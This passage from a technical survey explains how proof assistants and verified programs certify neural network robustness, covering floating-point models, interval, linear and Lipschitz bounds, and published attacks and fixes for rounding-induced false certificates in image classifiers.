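Coq also has built-in 64-bit floating-point numbers, added in version 8.11. The kernel evaluates them with the processor's own instructions, which makes long calculations fast. Proving something about them for all inputs requires axioms that tie each operation to a specification. The axiom for addition is:

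```
Axiom add_spec : forall x y,
  Prim2SF (x + y)%float = SF64add (Prim2SF x) (Prim2SF y).
```

`Prim2SF` unpacks a machine number into its sign, significant digits and exponent. `SF64add` adds two unpacked numbers using integer arithmetic defined in Coq. The false axiom about floating-point comparison mentioned earlier was of the same kind as `add_spec`. Unlike an axiom assumed for convenience, `add_spec` cannot be proved inside Coq, because it describes a processor. Coq's built-in floating-point numbers have 64 bits, so a proof about a 32-bit network still needs a model such as Flocq's.

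Lean takes the opposite approach. Its types `Float` and `Float32` are opaque to the kernel. Outside code implements their operations and the logic does not define them, so the kernel cannot calculate that 1.0 + 1.0 equals 2.0. A user can either have compiled code evaluate the claim and accept the answer, which adds one of the compiler-trusting axioms described earlier, or state new axioms about the operations.

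### The number layers of TorchLean

TorchLean gets around this opacity by letting the same network run on several kinds of number:

| Layer | What a number is | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Reals | An exact real number | Theorems about the ideal network |
| Rounded reals (`FP32`, `NF`) | A real number, rounded after every operation | Bounds on rounding error |
| Bit-level model (`IEEE32Exec`) | A 32-bit pattern with rules defined in Lean | Running a network inside Lean |
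| Runtime numbers | Whatever the compiled code or GPU returns | Speed |

The rounded reals follow Flocq's approach. `FP32` fixes the 32-bit format, while `NF` lets the user choose the base, the range of exponents and the rounding function. Each operation has a lemma that gives an error bound for the output (its distance from the exact value) in terms of error bounds for the inputs. Induction over the network's graph then bounds the error of the final output. Neither model contains infinities or NaN.

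`IEEE32Exec` includes both, as well as separate positive and negative zeros. George and colleagues prove that it agrees with the rounded reals whenever a calculation stays finite. For addition, the theorem is

toReal(add(x, y)) = round(toReal(x) + toReal(y)),

where toReal gives the real number that a bit pattern stands for. Similar theorems cover subtraction, multiplication, division, square root, minimum and maximum, and they combine into a result about any expression built from these operations. An error bound proved for the rounded reals therefore also holds for the bit-level calculation, provided that someone rules out overflow and NaN.

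TorchLean can also run interval arithmetic on these numbers, with a proof that the intervals contain the exact results. It rounds lower endpoints down and upper endpoints up. For 2²⁴ + 1, this gives the interval from 2²⁴ to 2²⁴ + 2, whereas ordinary rounding would give an interval containing only 2²⁴, which misses the exact sum.

The bit-level model is very slow. George and colleagues ran a step in the training of a neural controller both in Python and in TorchLean on `IEEE32Exec`. Python took about 0.015 seconds and TorchLean took about 1,212 seconds, roughly 80,000 times as long. Users who need speed use Lean's runtime floating-point numbers or the GPU instead.

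No theorem connects runtime floating-point operations to the bit-level model, `IEEE32Exec`. George and colleagues instead state the connection as a condition called `RuntimeFloat32MatchesIEEE32Exec`. Under this condition, for example, adding two finite numbers at runtime gives the same bits as `IEEE32Exec` when the result is finite. A theorem about a deployed network can take the condition as a hypothesis, which users must justify separately for each compiler, processor and library. For GPU routines, the corresponding condition must also specify the data layout, the precision and the order of summation. Where the developers have tested the agreement but not proved it, they record it as an assumption.

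IEEE 754 does not prescribe the results of functions such as exp and tanh, so two machines that both follow the standard can disagree on tanh(0.3). To make runs reproducible, TorchLean has its own fixed implementations of the exponential, logarithmic and hyperbolic functions. For rigorous bounds, it can call Arb/FLINT, an outside library that returns an interval containing the true value, but Lean's kernel checks neither the library nor its answer.

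Automatic verifiers outside the proof assistant have the same gap between real numbers and machine numbers. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that version 1.0 of the verifiers' common query format gave users no way to say which numbers a verifier should assume. Version 2.0 gives every input and output a type, such as a 64-bit floating-point number, and the paper defines the meaning of a query formally in Agda. The definition takes the meaning of the network file as a parameter, because the file's format, ONNX, still has no formal semantics. Declaring a type makes the query precise, but a verifier that calculates with real numbers may still answer it incorrectly.

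### How real-valued guarantees fail

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) was the first systematic attack on such guarantees. Its target was MIPVerify, a complete verifier, meaning one that should either prove a property or produce a counterexample. MIPVerify turns the question into an optimisation problem, which a commercial solver works on in 64-bit arithmetic. The networks were small convolutional ones, and the radii under the maximum norm were 0.1 for MNIST digits and 2/255 for CIFAR-10 photographs.

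In their attack, Jia and Rinard darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just verify it as robust, so that a further brightness change of less than 10⁻⁷ would have reversed the result. They used the verifier to find the point in the ball where the correct class had almost no lead over another class. Then they made random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to that point's pixels, staying inside the ball, until the network running in PyTorch assigned a different class.

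They tested the attack on 32 images from each dataset with five ways of computing the convolutions, 320 cases in all. It succeeded in 82 cases, 16 of the 160 with digits and 66 of the 160 with photographs. Winograd convolution, a fast GPU method with larger rounding errors than the others, accounted for 32 of the 82. The images were chosen to be borderline, so these figures give little indication of how often a guarantee fails for an ordinary photograph.

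CROWN, a verifier based on bound propagation, resisted the same attack. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the darkened ones, because its overestimates prevented it from certifying images so close to the limit of robustness. Jia and Rinard also made CROWN give a wrong result by choosing the network's weights themselves. Their network had two scores, one fixed at 10⁻⁷ and the other equal to a neuron that is zero throughout the ball in exact arithmetic, but only barely. CROWN certified that the fixed score is always higher, but in all five implementations rounding could activate the neuron and raise its score above the fixed one.

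Jia and Rinard reject the repair of verifying a slightly larger ball than needed, say 0.1 for a claim about 0.09999, because nobody has shown that such a margin is large enough, and an attacker who controls the weights can enlarge the rounding errors. An exact solver would help only if the network also ran in exact arithmetic. They see more promise in restricting activations to multiples of s₀ and weights to multiples of s₁, which makes every exact dot product a multiple of s₀s₁. Rounding to the nearest such multiple then recovers the exact value, as long as the error stays below half of s₀s₁. They did not measure how much any of these repairs would reduce the certified radius.

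#### Backdoors triggered by the machine

Some verifiers track rounding, but only to ensure that their bounds contain the exact output. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that the output a machine computes can still fall outside those bounds. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, every step is exact when 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ is evaluated from left to right, so careful interval arithmetic returns the single value 2, which is also the true sum. If the machine instead computes 2²⁴ + 1 + 1 − 2²⁴, both ones are lost to rounding and the answer is 0, outside the interval.

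They prove that the intervals computed by interval methods can miss the network's computed output whenever the machine may add terms in any order. If the order is known and the verifier follows it with the same precision and rounding, its intervals contain that output. If the order is unknown, the verifier could instead look for the orders that give the smallest and largest results, but they suspect that this problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method would exist for long sums.

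To test real tools, they hid sums of this kind in an MNIST network. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly under the intended conditions, but if a sum came out differently, it switched to wrong answers and accuracy fell to 0.11%. One version switched in 32-bit arithmetic but not in 64-bit. Another switched depending on the order of addition. On the same GPU with the same software, its accuracy was 0.11% when PyTorch processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time.

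Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on the first 100 test images. Every configuration missed the backdoor that reacted to precision and the hardest of the three that reacted to order. Six also missed the intermediate one, and all ten caught the easiest. The hardest backdoor never fired in the eight environments they tried, so the verifiers' failure to catch it concerns orders that a machine could use, not ones they observed. They propose no repair.

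The order-independent bound from earlier covers their examples. In the sum above, the absolute values add up to about 2²⁵ and γ₄ is about 2⁻²², so the permitted error is about 8. The resulting interval, from −6 to 10, contains both 2 and 0. It is far too wide to be useful, but a wide interval is appropriate because machines can get this sum so wrong. For an ordinary network, the bound's usefulness depends on how much width it adds.

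### Certificates that allow for rounding

Murray answers that question for certificates based on Lipschitz bounds. These follow the earlier argument, except that L now limits how fast the lead itself can shrink, so a lead of more than Lε is enough. L is usually much larger than necessary, and the surplus might absorb any rounding. Murray tested whether it does on a certifier that Tobler and colleagues had verified in the language Dafny. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, so any failure must come from rounding in the network itself.

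False certificates exist, but they are hard to find for normally trained networks. Murray searched near the decision boundary and found 30 for each of three networks, at Euclidean radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter in practice. At the radii people use, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search around every certified test image found none.

Changing the weights brings the problem into that range. Murray added a constant of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted its effect again in the output layer. In exact arithmetic these changes almost cancel, and the certificates stay the same because constants do not affect a Lipschitz bound. But 32-bit numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, and the output layer's rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers it adds. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier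 still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but for 24 of them the search found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes gave 204 false certificates for pictures of clothing (2.5% of those issued) and 370 for CIFAR-10 (7.9%). The search can miss cases, so the true numbers may be higher.

#### The corrected test

A larger L would not solve this. Rounding can move an output by a fixed amount between two inputs that are almost identical, so Murray does not look for a Lipschitz bound on the floating-point network. Murray keeps L for the exact network and bounds the rounding separately. Let m be the exact lead of the predicted class over some other class, and m̂ the computed one. Suppose the two differ by at most E₀ at the centre c and by at most E₁ anywhere in the ball. Then for every input x in the ball that the format can represent,

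m̂(x) ≥ m(x) − E₁ ≥ m(c) − Lε − E₁ ≥ m̂(c) − E₀ − Lε − E₁.

If the last expression is positive for every other class, the computed class cannot change.

A layer-by-layer calculation produces the bounds E₀ and E₁. It tracks r, an upper bound on the length of the exact vector leaving each layer, and D, an upper bound on the distance between the exact and computed vectors. At the input, r is ‖c‖ + ε and D is zero. Each layer multiplies D by slightly more than the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector, then adds new rounding error roughly in proportion to r. Before applying the error model to a layer, the calculation uses r + D to confirm that no product or sum there can overflow. The theory requires activation functions that introduce no rounding of their own, so it covers ReLU but not tanh or the sigmoid.

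Murray reports the cost as a fall in the share of test inputs certified at a fixed radius. A less pessimistic variant also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and uses the measured values to tighten D and r:

| Network | Radius ε | Exact arithmetic | Allowing for rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
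| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS-1024 (particle physics) | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST-ByClass (characters) | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST-Balanced (characters) | 0.3 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The test also reduces the radius at which an input can be certified. An input now needs a lead of Lε + E₀ + E₁, so in exact arithmetic it would have passed at a radius larger by (E₀ + E₁)/L. For CIFAR-10, Murray finds that E₀ + E₁ is on average 1.09 times Lε, so the loss in radius is roughly 0.15, which is more than the certified radius of 0.141. For EMNIST-ByClass, the ratio is 0.08 and the loss is about 0.02, compared with a certified radius of 0.3.

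Those two networks have the same hidden layers, so their size does not explain the difference. Rounding error grows with the length of the input vector, while the lead needed to pass the exact test grows with ε. CIFAR-10 images are long vectors certified at a small radius, so the starting value of r is 207 times ε, compared with 35 times ε for EMNIST-ByClass.

The corrected test rejected every false certificate that Murray had found, and it certified nothing at the usual radii on the three altered networks. In 64-bit arithmetic, the correction did not reduce the number of inputs certified. In 16-bit arithmetic, the test certified no inputs, because nu is 1.5 for CIFAR-10's 3,072 input values and the error bound is useless.

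ERAN, an older verifier that also accounts for rounding, lost much more certified accuracy. Its single-precision GPU analysis proved at most 0.02% of inputs both robust and correctly classified on four of the five image networks. Murray also tried a more generous version of ERAN's analysis that underestimates rounding error. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy fell from 41.26% in exact arithmetic to 3.00%, while that of Murray's certifier with measurements fell from 35.95% to 27.52%. ERAN had the easier task, because the cube it checked lies inside the round ball that Murray's certifier checked.

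#### What the Coq proof covers

Murray proved all the numbered results in Coq, except for the extension to programs that replace tiny results with zero. Coq's `Print Assumptions` command lists at most sixteen names for any of them. Six come from Coq's standard library, including the three logical axioms behind its real numbers. The other ten concern the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. They assert that such a function exists and has nine properties, such as that the norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms. Murray assumed these ten for convenience and could have proved them from a definition of the norm. Murray developed the proofs with the AI systems Claude Code and ChatGPT, and audited the definitions, axioms and main statements by hand.

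The certifier must also guard against its own rounding errors, especially when computing the spectral norms. Tobler and colleagues used exact fractions, which took tens of hours for the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network. Murray's method computes the slow matrix products in 64-bit arithmetic, bounds their error and adds that bound to the result. A Coq proof shows that the answer is never too small. Computing all the norms for that network this way takes 19.5 seconds.

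A Python program of about 2,000 lines produced the results. Murray audited it and compared it with the verified certifier, but did not verify it. The program ran the networks one operation at a time on a CPU, after tests that the CPU's arithmetic matched the floating-point model. The theory does not yet cover GPU routines that fuse several operations into one, or accelerators that multiply in 16 bits and add in 32.

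## Proving robustness bounds inside the proof assistant

An ε-ball contains infinitely many inputs, so a robustness proof has to cover them with a finite calculation. Deciding exactly whether one class leads throughout the ball is NP-complete, and no known method does it quickly for every network. Faster methods compute bounds that are guaranteed to contain the true scores but may be too wide to show whether one class always leads. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes interval bound propagation as the method that needs the least computation. It is also the easiest to prove correct.

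### Interval propagation

Interval propagation gives every number in the network a lower bound l and an upper bound u. Under the maximum norm, the ε-ball is already a box of intervals, one for each input. The method computes each layer's intervals from those of the previous layer. A step is sound if its outputs lie in their intervals whenever its inputs lie in theirs.

ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of an interval is sound. Lean's library already has the inequality that the proof needs:

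```
theorem relu_sound {l u x : ℝ} (hl : l ≤ x) (hu : x ≤ u) :
    max 0 l ≤ max 0 x ∧ max 0 x ≤ max 0 u :=
  ⟨max_le_max le_rfl hl, max_le_max le_rfl hu⟩
```

For an affine layer, consider first a single product wx with l ≤ x ≤ u. If w is positive, then wl ≤ wx ≤ wu. If w is negative, multiplication reverses the order, so wu ≤ wx ≤ wl. A neuron adds up many such products and a bias, and inequalities can be added term by term. George and colleagues write the result by splitting the weight matrix into W = W⁺ − W⁻, where neither part has negative entries:

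lower bound = W⁺l − W⁻u + b

upper bound = W⁺u − W⁻l + b

Each of these bounds is exact for a single neuron, because some corner of the box attains it.

Joining two sound steps gives another sound step. In the following Lean code, f and g are layers, and F and G are the procedures that compute their bounds:

```
def Sound {α β : Type} (f : α → β) (F : Set α → Set β) : Prop :=
  ∀ B x, x ∈ B → f x ∈ F B

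theorem Sound.comp {α β γ : Type} {f : α → β} {g : β → γ}
    {F : Set α → Set β} {G : Set β → Set γ}
    (hg : Sound g G) (hf : Sound f F) : Sound (g ∘ f) (G ∘ F) :=
  fun B x hx => hg (F B) (f x) (hf B x hx)
```

If x lies in B, then f(x) lies in F(B), so g(f(x)) lies in G(F(B)). Induction over a list of layers uses this lemma once per layer.

TorchLean represents networks as graphs, so George and colleagues use induction over the ordered nodes instead. Their first theorem says that if the inputs lie in their boxes, each value follows from earlier values by the network's rules, and each box follows from earlier boxes by the interval rules, then every value lies in its box. This holds whatever program produced the values and boxes. A second theorem shows that TorchLean's own evaluation and propagation procedures meet these conditions.

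Both theorems apply only at nodes that have a value and a box. The procedures return nothing if a parameter is missing or sizes don't match. A missing box is harmless because it can't certify anything, but a missing value makes the theorem hold trivially at that node. Anyone who relies on the bounds should therefore also prove that the evaluator returns a value.

In the final step, if the lower bound on the score for class y exceeds the upper bound for every other class, the network assigns class y to every input in the box.

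### A worked network

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

y₁ = h₁ + h₂, y₂ = h₂ − h₁ + 0.5

At the centre (1, 0), both hidden values are 1 and the scores are 2 and 0.5, so the answer is class 1. Interval propagation gives these ranges for two radii under the maximum norm:

| Quantity | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
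| x₂ | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| h₁ and h₂ | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| y₁ | 1.6 to 2.4 | 1.2 to 2.8 |
| y₂ | 0.1 to 0.9 | −0.3 to 1.3 |

At ε = 0.1, the first score is at least 1.6 and the second is at most 0.9, which proves that the class is constant. At ε = 0.2, the bounds are 1.2 and 1.3, so they don't settle whether the class is constant.

The class is constant for every radius below 0.375. The term h₂ cancels in the difference y₁ − y₂ = 2h₁ − 0.5, so class 1 has the higher score whenever h₁ exceeds 0.25, and within the ball h₁ is at least 1 − 2ε. Interval propagation can prove this only below half that radius, 0.1875, because it bounds the two scores separately. The lowest possible y₁ needs h₂ = 0.6 and the highest possible y₂ needs h₂ = 1.4, but no single input gives both values.

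A simple improvement is to subtract the two rows of the last layer before propagating the bounds. At ε = 0.2, the difference 2h₁ − 0.5 then lies between 0.7 and 2.3, which proves robustness. The soundness proof applies the same affine lemma to a different row. Subtracting first removes the loss of precision in the last layer, but earlier layers still lose information about how their neurons are related.

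For a network this small, a person can prove robustness directly:

```
example (x₁ x₂ : ℝ) (h₁ : |x₁ - 1| ≤ 1/10) (h₂ : |x₂| ≤ 1/10) :
    max 0 (x₁ + x₂) - max 0 (x₁ - x₂) + 1/2 <
      max 0 (x₁ - x₂) + max 0 (x₁ + x₂) := by
  rw [abs_le] at h₁ h₂
  have h := le_max_right (0 : ℝ) (x₁ - x₂)
  linarith [h₁.1, h₂.2]
```

The tactic `linarith` proves linear inequalities and finds the cancellation of h₂ automatically. The same proof works with 37/100 in place of 1/10.

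In larger networks, the intervals widen quickly. The width of a neuron's interval is the sum of its input widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. In the worked network, widths grow from 2ε at the inputs to 8ε at the scores. A neuron with 784 inputs and weights of ±0.05 multiplies the width by about 39 in one layer. Plain intervals therefore seldom prove anything about a deep network unless training kept them narrow.

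### Linear bounds

Verifiers such as CROWN reduce this loss by bounding each neuron between two linear functions of the network's input, instead of between two numbers. Around (1, 0), both ReLUs receive only positive inputs for every radius below 0.5 and return them unchanged, so the scores are exactly y₁ = 2x₁ and y₂ = 2x₂ + 0.5. At ε = 0.2, the first is at least 1.6 and the second at most 0.9. This method proves robustness for every radius below 0.375.

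It has to approximate when a ReLU's input z can have either sign, that is, when l < 0 < u. The approximation is

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α is any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u). To prove the upper bound, suppose first that z ≤ 0. ReLU(z) is then 0, and the right side is at least 0 because z ≥ l. If z > 0, multiplying out the inequality reduces it to z ≤ u. The lower bound holds because αz is at most z for positive z and at most 0 for negative z. Since every α in the range is sound, an untrusted program can choose the values that give the tightest result.

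The approximation matters if the ball is centred at (1, −1) instead, with ε = 0.6. The input to the second ReLU, x₁ + x₂, then ranges from −1.2 to 1.2, so

h₂ ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 0.6.

The first ReLU receives at least 0.8, so h₁ = x₁ − x₂ exactly. Substituting both into the second score gives

y₂ ≤ −0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.1,

which is at most 0.3 in the ball. The first score is at least 0.8, so the class is constant. Interval propagation gives the same bound for y₁ but only y₂ ≤ 0.9, and it fails. The true maximum of y₂ is −0.3, so the linear bound is itself far from exact.

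George and colleagues prove their whole-graph theorem for intervals and state the inequality above for individual ReLUs. If TorchLean has no linear rule for an operation, it uses the interval bounds as constant linear functions, which is sound but less precise.

### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz bound limits how much one class's lead over another can change when the input changes. Under the maximum norm, a matrix multiplies distances by at most its largest row sum of absolute values, which is 2 for the first layer of the worked network. ReLU never increases a distance. The difference y₁ − y₂ = 2h₁ − 0.5 changes at most twice as fast as the hidden values. Multiplying these factors gives a Lipschitz bound of L = 4. The lead at (1, 0) is 1.5, so the class stays the same within radius ε whenever 4ε < 1.5, which again gives every radius below 0.375.

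The method does much worse at (−1, 0). Both ReLUs are off there, and the scores are 0 and 0.5, so class 2 leads by 0.5. The scores stay the same within a radius of 0.5 because the ReLUs stay off. But L = 4 has to hold for the whole plane, including where the ReLUs are on, so the method proves robustness only for radii below 0.125.

The following table gives the radius up to which each method proves robustness. The interval and linear methods compare separately bounded scores:

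| Centre | True limit | Intervals | Linear bounds | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.375 | 0.1875 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| (1, −1) | 0.875 | 0.583 | 0.7 | 0.875 |
| (−1, 0) | 0.625 | 0.583 | 0.6 | 0.125 |

For this network, bounding the difference of the scores directly would make intervals and linear bounds exact at all three centres. The advantage of the Lipschitz bound is that it is calculated only once for the whole network. Certifying an input then takes only the network's scores and a comparison for each competing class, while the other two methods must go through the whole network again for every ball.

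### Calculating with the weights

The soundness proofs hold for all weights, but applying them to a particular network requires arithmetic on its weights, which accounts for most of the computation.

The usual technique is called proof by reflection. A user writes a function `check` that propagates bounds and returns true or false, then proves once that

check N B y = true implies that network N gives class y throughout the box B.

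The only remaining step for a given network and box is to show that `check` returns true. The function has to use rational or similar numbers, because the proof assistant's real numbers can't be evaluated.

There are several ways to run the check:

| Method | Examples | Addition to the trusted base |
|---|---|---|
| Build a proof of each arithmetic step | Lean's `norm_num`, Isabelle's `simp` | Nothing |
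| Evaluate inside the kernel | Lean's `decide +kernel`, Coq's `vm_compute` | Nothing outside the kernel, though the kernel itself includes fast arithmetic or a fast evaluator |
| Compile the check and accept its answer | Lean's `native_decide`, Coq's `native_compute`, Isabelle's `eval` | A compiler or code generator |
| Turn the check into a separate program | Coq's extraction to OCaml | The translation, the compiler and the code that reads the weights |

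Proving each step of the calculation is the slowest method, because even a modest image classifier needs hundreds of thousands of multiplications for each ball of inputs. Compiled code is much faster. Lean records its use as an extra axiom, but Coq's `Print Assumptions` does not list `native_compute`. A separate program can be just as fast, but its answer stays outside the proof assistant, so the theorem covers the algorithm and not the particular network.

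Exact arithmetic also slows down as the network gets deeper. Multiplying two numbers of 24 binary digits gives a product of up to 48 digits, and each further layer can add 24 or more. A checker can keep the numbers short by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up after every layer, which makes the intervals slightly wider but keeps them sound.

### Results in Isabelle and Lean

Brucker and Stell describe their Isabelle case studies as small. One is the compass network mentioned earlier, which they model as a graph, as lists and as matrices. The other is a network that classifies lines, which they model as lists and as matrices. Their general theory of Lipschitz bounds is larger and fills 56 pages of the printed proofs.

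LeanCert is a Lean library for numerical calculations with proofs. According to its announcement in a Lean community discussion, it uses reflection, in which general theorems connect true-or-false checks to mathematical properties. The checks run on exact rationals or on faster dyadic numbers (integers times powers of two). Users can search for good bounds in Python without trusting the search, because Lean checks the results.

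LeanCert's *Neural Network Verification Example* uses a network with the same hidden layer as the worked network and a single output, h₁ + h₂. Both inputs range from 0.4 to 0.6. The theorem proves that the output always lies in the interval LeanCert computes. A hand calculation puts h₁ between 0 and 0.2 and h₂ between 0.8 and 1.2, so the interval is 0.8 to 1.4. The output's true range is 0.8 to 1.2.

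The theorem's statement refers to the computed interval without giving its endpoints, so it would be true even if the interval were uselessly wide. A user who wants to know, say, that the output exceeds 0.5 still has to evaluate the lower endpoint. A comment in the file gives the output as 2x, where x is the first input, but this is right only when the first input is at least as large as the second. The mistake doesn't affect the theorem, since Lean ignores comments, but a reader could easily think Lean had checked the comment.

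George and colleagues certify a handwritten-digit classifier that consists of one affine layer with no activation function. It takes the 64 pixels of an 8-by-8 image as input and outputs ten scores. It classifies 349 of 360 test images correctly, and TorchLean certifies 318 as robust at ε = 0.02 under the maximum norm. Each check takes 0.032 milliseconds on average and 0.057 at most. This speed suggests that the checks run as compiled code, because evaluating several hundred multiplications in the kernel would take much longer.

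A purely affine classifier doesn't really need bound propagation. In the worst case, the lead of class y over class k falls by exactly ε times the sum of the absolute differences between their weights, so if pixel values are not limited, a short formula decides robustness exactly. The example tests the path from a trained model to a checked claim more than the method's precision.

George and colleagues also tried 30 problems about fully connected MNIST networks, in the format of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. For each problem, the program either proves the property or returns "unknown":

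| Method | Proved | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, in Lean | 0 of 30 | 6.05 s |
| Linear bounds, in Lean | 6 of 30 | 22.60 s |
| Linear bounds with imported values of α, in Lean | 6 of 30 | 14.21 s |
| α-CROWN outside Lean, on a CPU | 13 of 30 | 8.39 s |
| α-CROWN outside Lean, on a GPU | 13 of 30 | 7.67 s |

Importing the values of α saved time but did not increase the number of properties proved. George and colleagues conclude that tighter results usually need more information from the external verifier, such as better bounds on intermediate layers or a division of the box into smaller parts.

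They describe the Lean results as "Lean-verified", but these runs used Lean's 64-bit runtime type `Float`. A compiled Lean program ran the checks, and the kernel did not check a theorem about any of these networks. `Float` is opaque to the kernel, so the kernel also cannot establish that the computed bounds contain the true scores.

### A certifier verified in Dafny

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, verified an entire certifying program based on Lipschitz bounds. They used Dafny, a program verifier rather than a proof assistant. Programmers annotate each procedure with conditions that must hold before and after it runs, and Dafny turns these into logical formulas for an automatic solver to prove. No small kernel rechecks the solver's work, so the trusted base includes Dafny's translation, the solver and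 the compiler.

Their work began from an unverified certifier by Leino and colleagues, in which they found three faults:

- It underestimated Lipschitz bounds for layers with small weights, because it added 10⁻⁹ to a vector's length to avoid dividing by zero.
- It certified any input whose scores were all equal, at every radius, although a tie lies on the boundary between classes.
- Rounding reduced its Lipschitz bounds to zero when weights were extremely small.

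An attacker could exploit the first fault by choosing the weights. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer while doubling those of the last, which hardly affects the true Lipschitz bounds. The unverified certifier then reported that 98.42% of test images were correctly classified and robust at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. For 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, Tobler and colleagues found an image within that radius that the network classified differently, although the certifier had reported robustness.

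#### How the proof works

The verified program computes a Lipschitz bound for the difference between each pair of class scores. It subtracts one class's row of weights in the last layer from the other's and bounds the Euclidean length of the result. It then works backwards through the earlier layers, multiplying by a bound on each weight matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

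The proof uses a loop invariant, a condition that holds before and after every pass through the loop. Here the invariant is that the current number is a Lipschitz bound for the layers covered so far. Two lemmas prove the invariant for the last layer, and a third shows that adding an earlier layer multiplies the bound by at most that layer's spectral norm. Once the loop has covered every layer, the invariant gives a bound for the whole network.

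Most of the remaining work is computing the spectral norms. Leino and colleagues used power iteration, which repeatedly applies the matrix and its transpose to a random vector. This approaches the norm from below, so stopping early gives a Lipschitz bound that is too small. Tobler and colleagues used Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It replaces a matrix M by MᵀM several times, then computes the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), which is never smaller than the spectral norm. Each replacement squares the spectral norm, so taking one square root per step gives an upper bound for the original matrix.

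For the first layer of the worked network, the true spectral norm is √2 ≈ 1.414. The Frobenius norm gives an upper bound of 2, which Gram iteration tightens to 1.682 after one step, 1.542 after two and 1.477 after three. At the centre (1, 0), these tighter bounds raise the certified Euclidean radius from 0.375 to 0.446, 0.486 and 0.508, compared with a true limit of 0.530.

The matrix entries would soon become enormous, so the program rescales the matrix after each step and truncates its entries to 16 decimal places. It then adds a bound on the truncation error to the result. It computes square roots by Heron's method, which repeatedly replaces an estimate r of √x with the average of r and x/r. If the first estimate is at least √x, no later estimate falls below √x.

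#### What the proof assumes

Tobler and colleagues take three mathematical facts as axioms. The first is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds a dot product by the product of the two vectors' lengths. Gram iteration uses the other two, which are that the spectral norm of MᵀM is the square of the spectral norm of M, and that the Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm. Tobler and colleagues also state properties of the square root and the spectral norm without defining either, which assumes that numbers with those properties exist. All these assumptions are standard mathematics and could be proved in a proof assistant with a good library.

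The restrictions on the network matter more in practice. The network must be fully connected, use only ReLU and have no biases, although Tobler and colleagues expect biases to be easy to add. The specification also models the network in exact arithmetic, so the program's certificates can fail for the floating-point network, as the examples in the previous section showed.

Within these limits, the verified program was almost as precise as the unverified one. On MNIST, it certified 0.02 percentage points fewer test images. Attacks on the same network showed that at most 1.72 percentage points more could have been robust. Once the program has computed the Lipschitz bounds, it certifies an output in about 8 milliseconds, regardless of the network's size.

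Training the networks to have small Lipschitz bounds lowered their accuracy on harder tasks. The CIFAR-10 network classifies 57.7% of photographs correctly, about 30 percentage points below the most advanced networks trained in this way.

### The largest networks

Murray applied the method to larger networks and test sets in 2026, with the correction for rounding described earlier. The next table gives the share of test inputs that each network classifies correctly, and the share for which the answer is both correct and certified. It also compares the time each program needs to compute the norms once for the whole network:

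| Network | Weights | Correct | Correct and certified, exact arithmetic | Correct and certified, with rounding | Norms, Dafny program | Norms, Murray's program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 216,000 | 98.40% | 95.40% | 95.31% | 17 min | 5.5 s |
| Fashion MNIST | 399,000 | 89.10% | 79.54% | 79.08% | 20 min | 10.3 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.82 million | 57.74% | 35.95% | 27.52% | 19 h | 19.5 s |
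| EMNIST-ByClass | 655,000 | 83.07% | 75.37% | 75.01% | not run | 18.4 s |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 2.26 million | 83.59% | 71.25% | 70.06% | not run | 90.8 s |
| HIGGS-1024 | 4.23 million | 71.91% | 62.69% | 61.97% | not run | 192.4 s |

The figures that include rounding come from Murray's variant that also measures a 64-bit run of the network. Certifying an input this way takes 5 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop. Murray ran the certification on all 500,000 inputs in the HIGGS test set.

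Allowing for rounding lowers the pass rate more for wider networks. Murray trained four HIGGS networks with hidden layers of 128 to 1,024 neurons. In exact arithmetic, about 82.5% of inputs passed at every width. Allowing for rounding without the measurements reduced this rate by 0.42 percentage points for the narrowest network and 5.93 for the widest. Using the measurements limited the reduction to at most 1.4 points.

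Tobler and colleagues verified the Dafny program that issues the certificates, whereas Murray proved only the underlying theorems in Coq and ran an unverified Python program. There is therefore no Coq theorem that any of these six networks is robust around a particular input. Proving one would mean importing the weights into Coq and repeating the calculation there. For the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network, the first step of Gram iteration alone takes about 800 million multiplications, or about half that if the program uses the symmetry of the result.

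## Using results from external neural network verifiers

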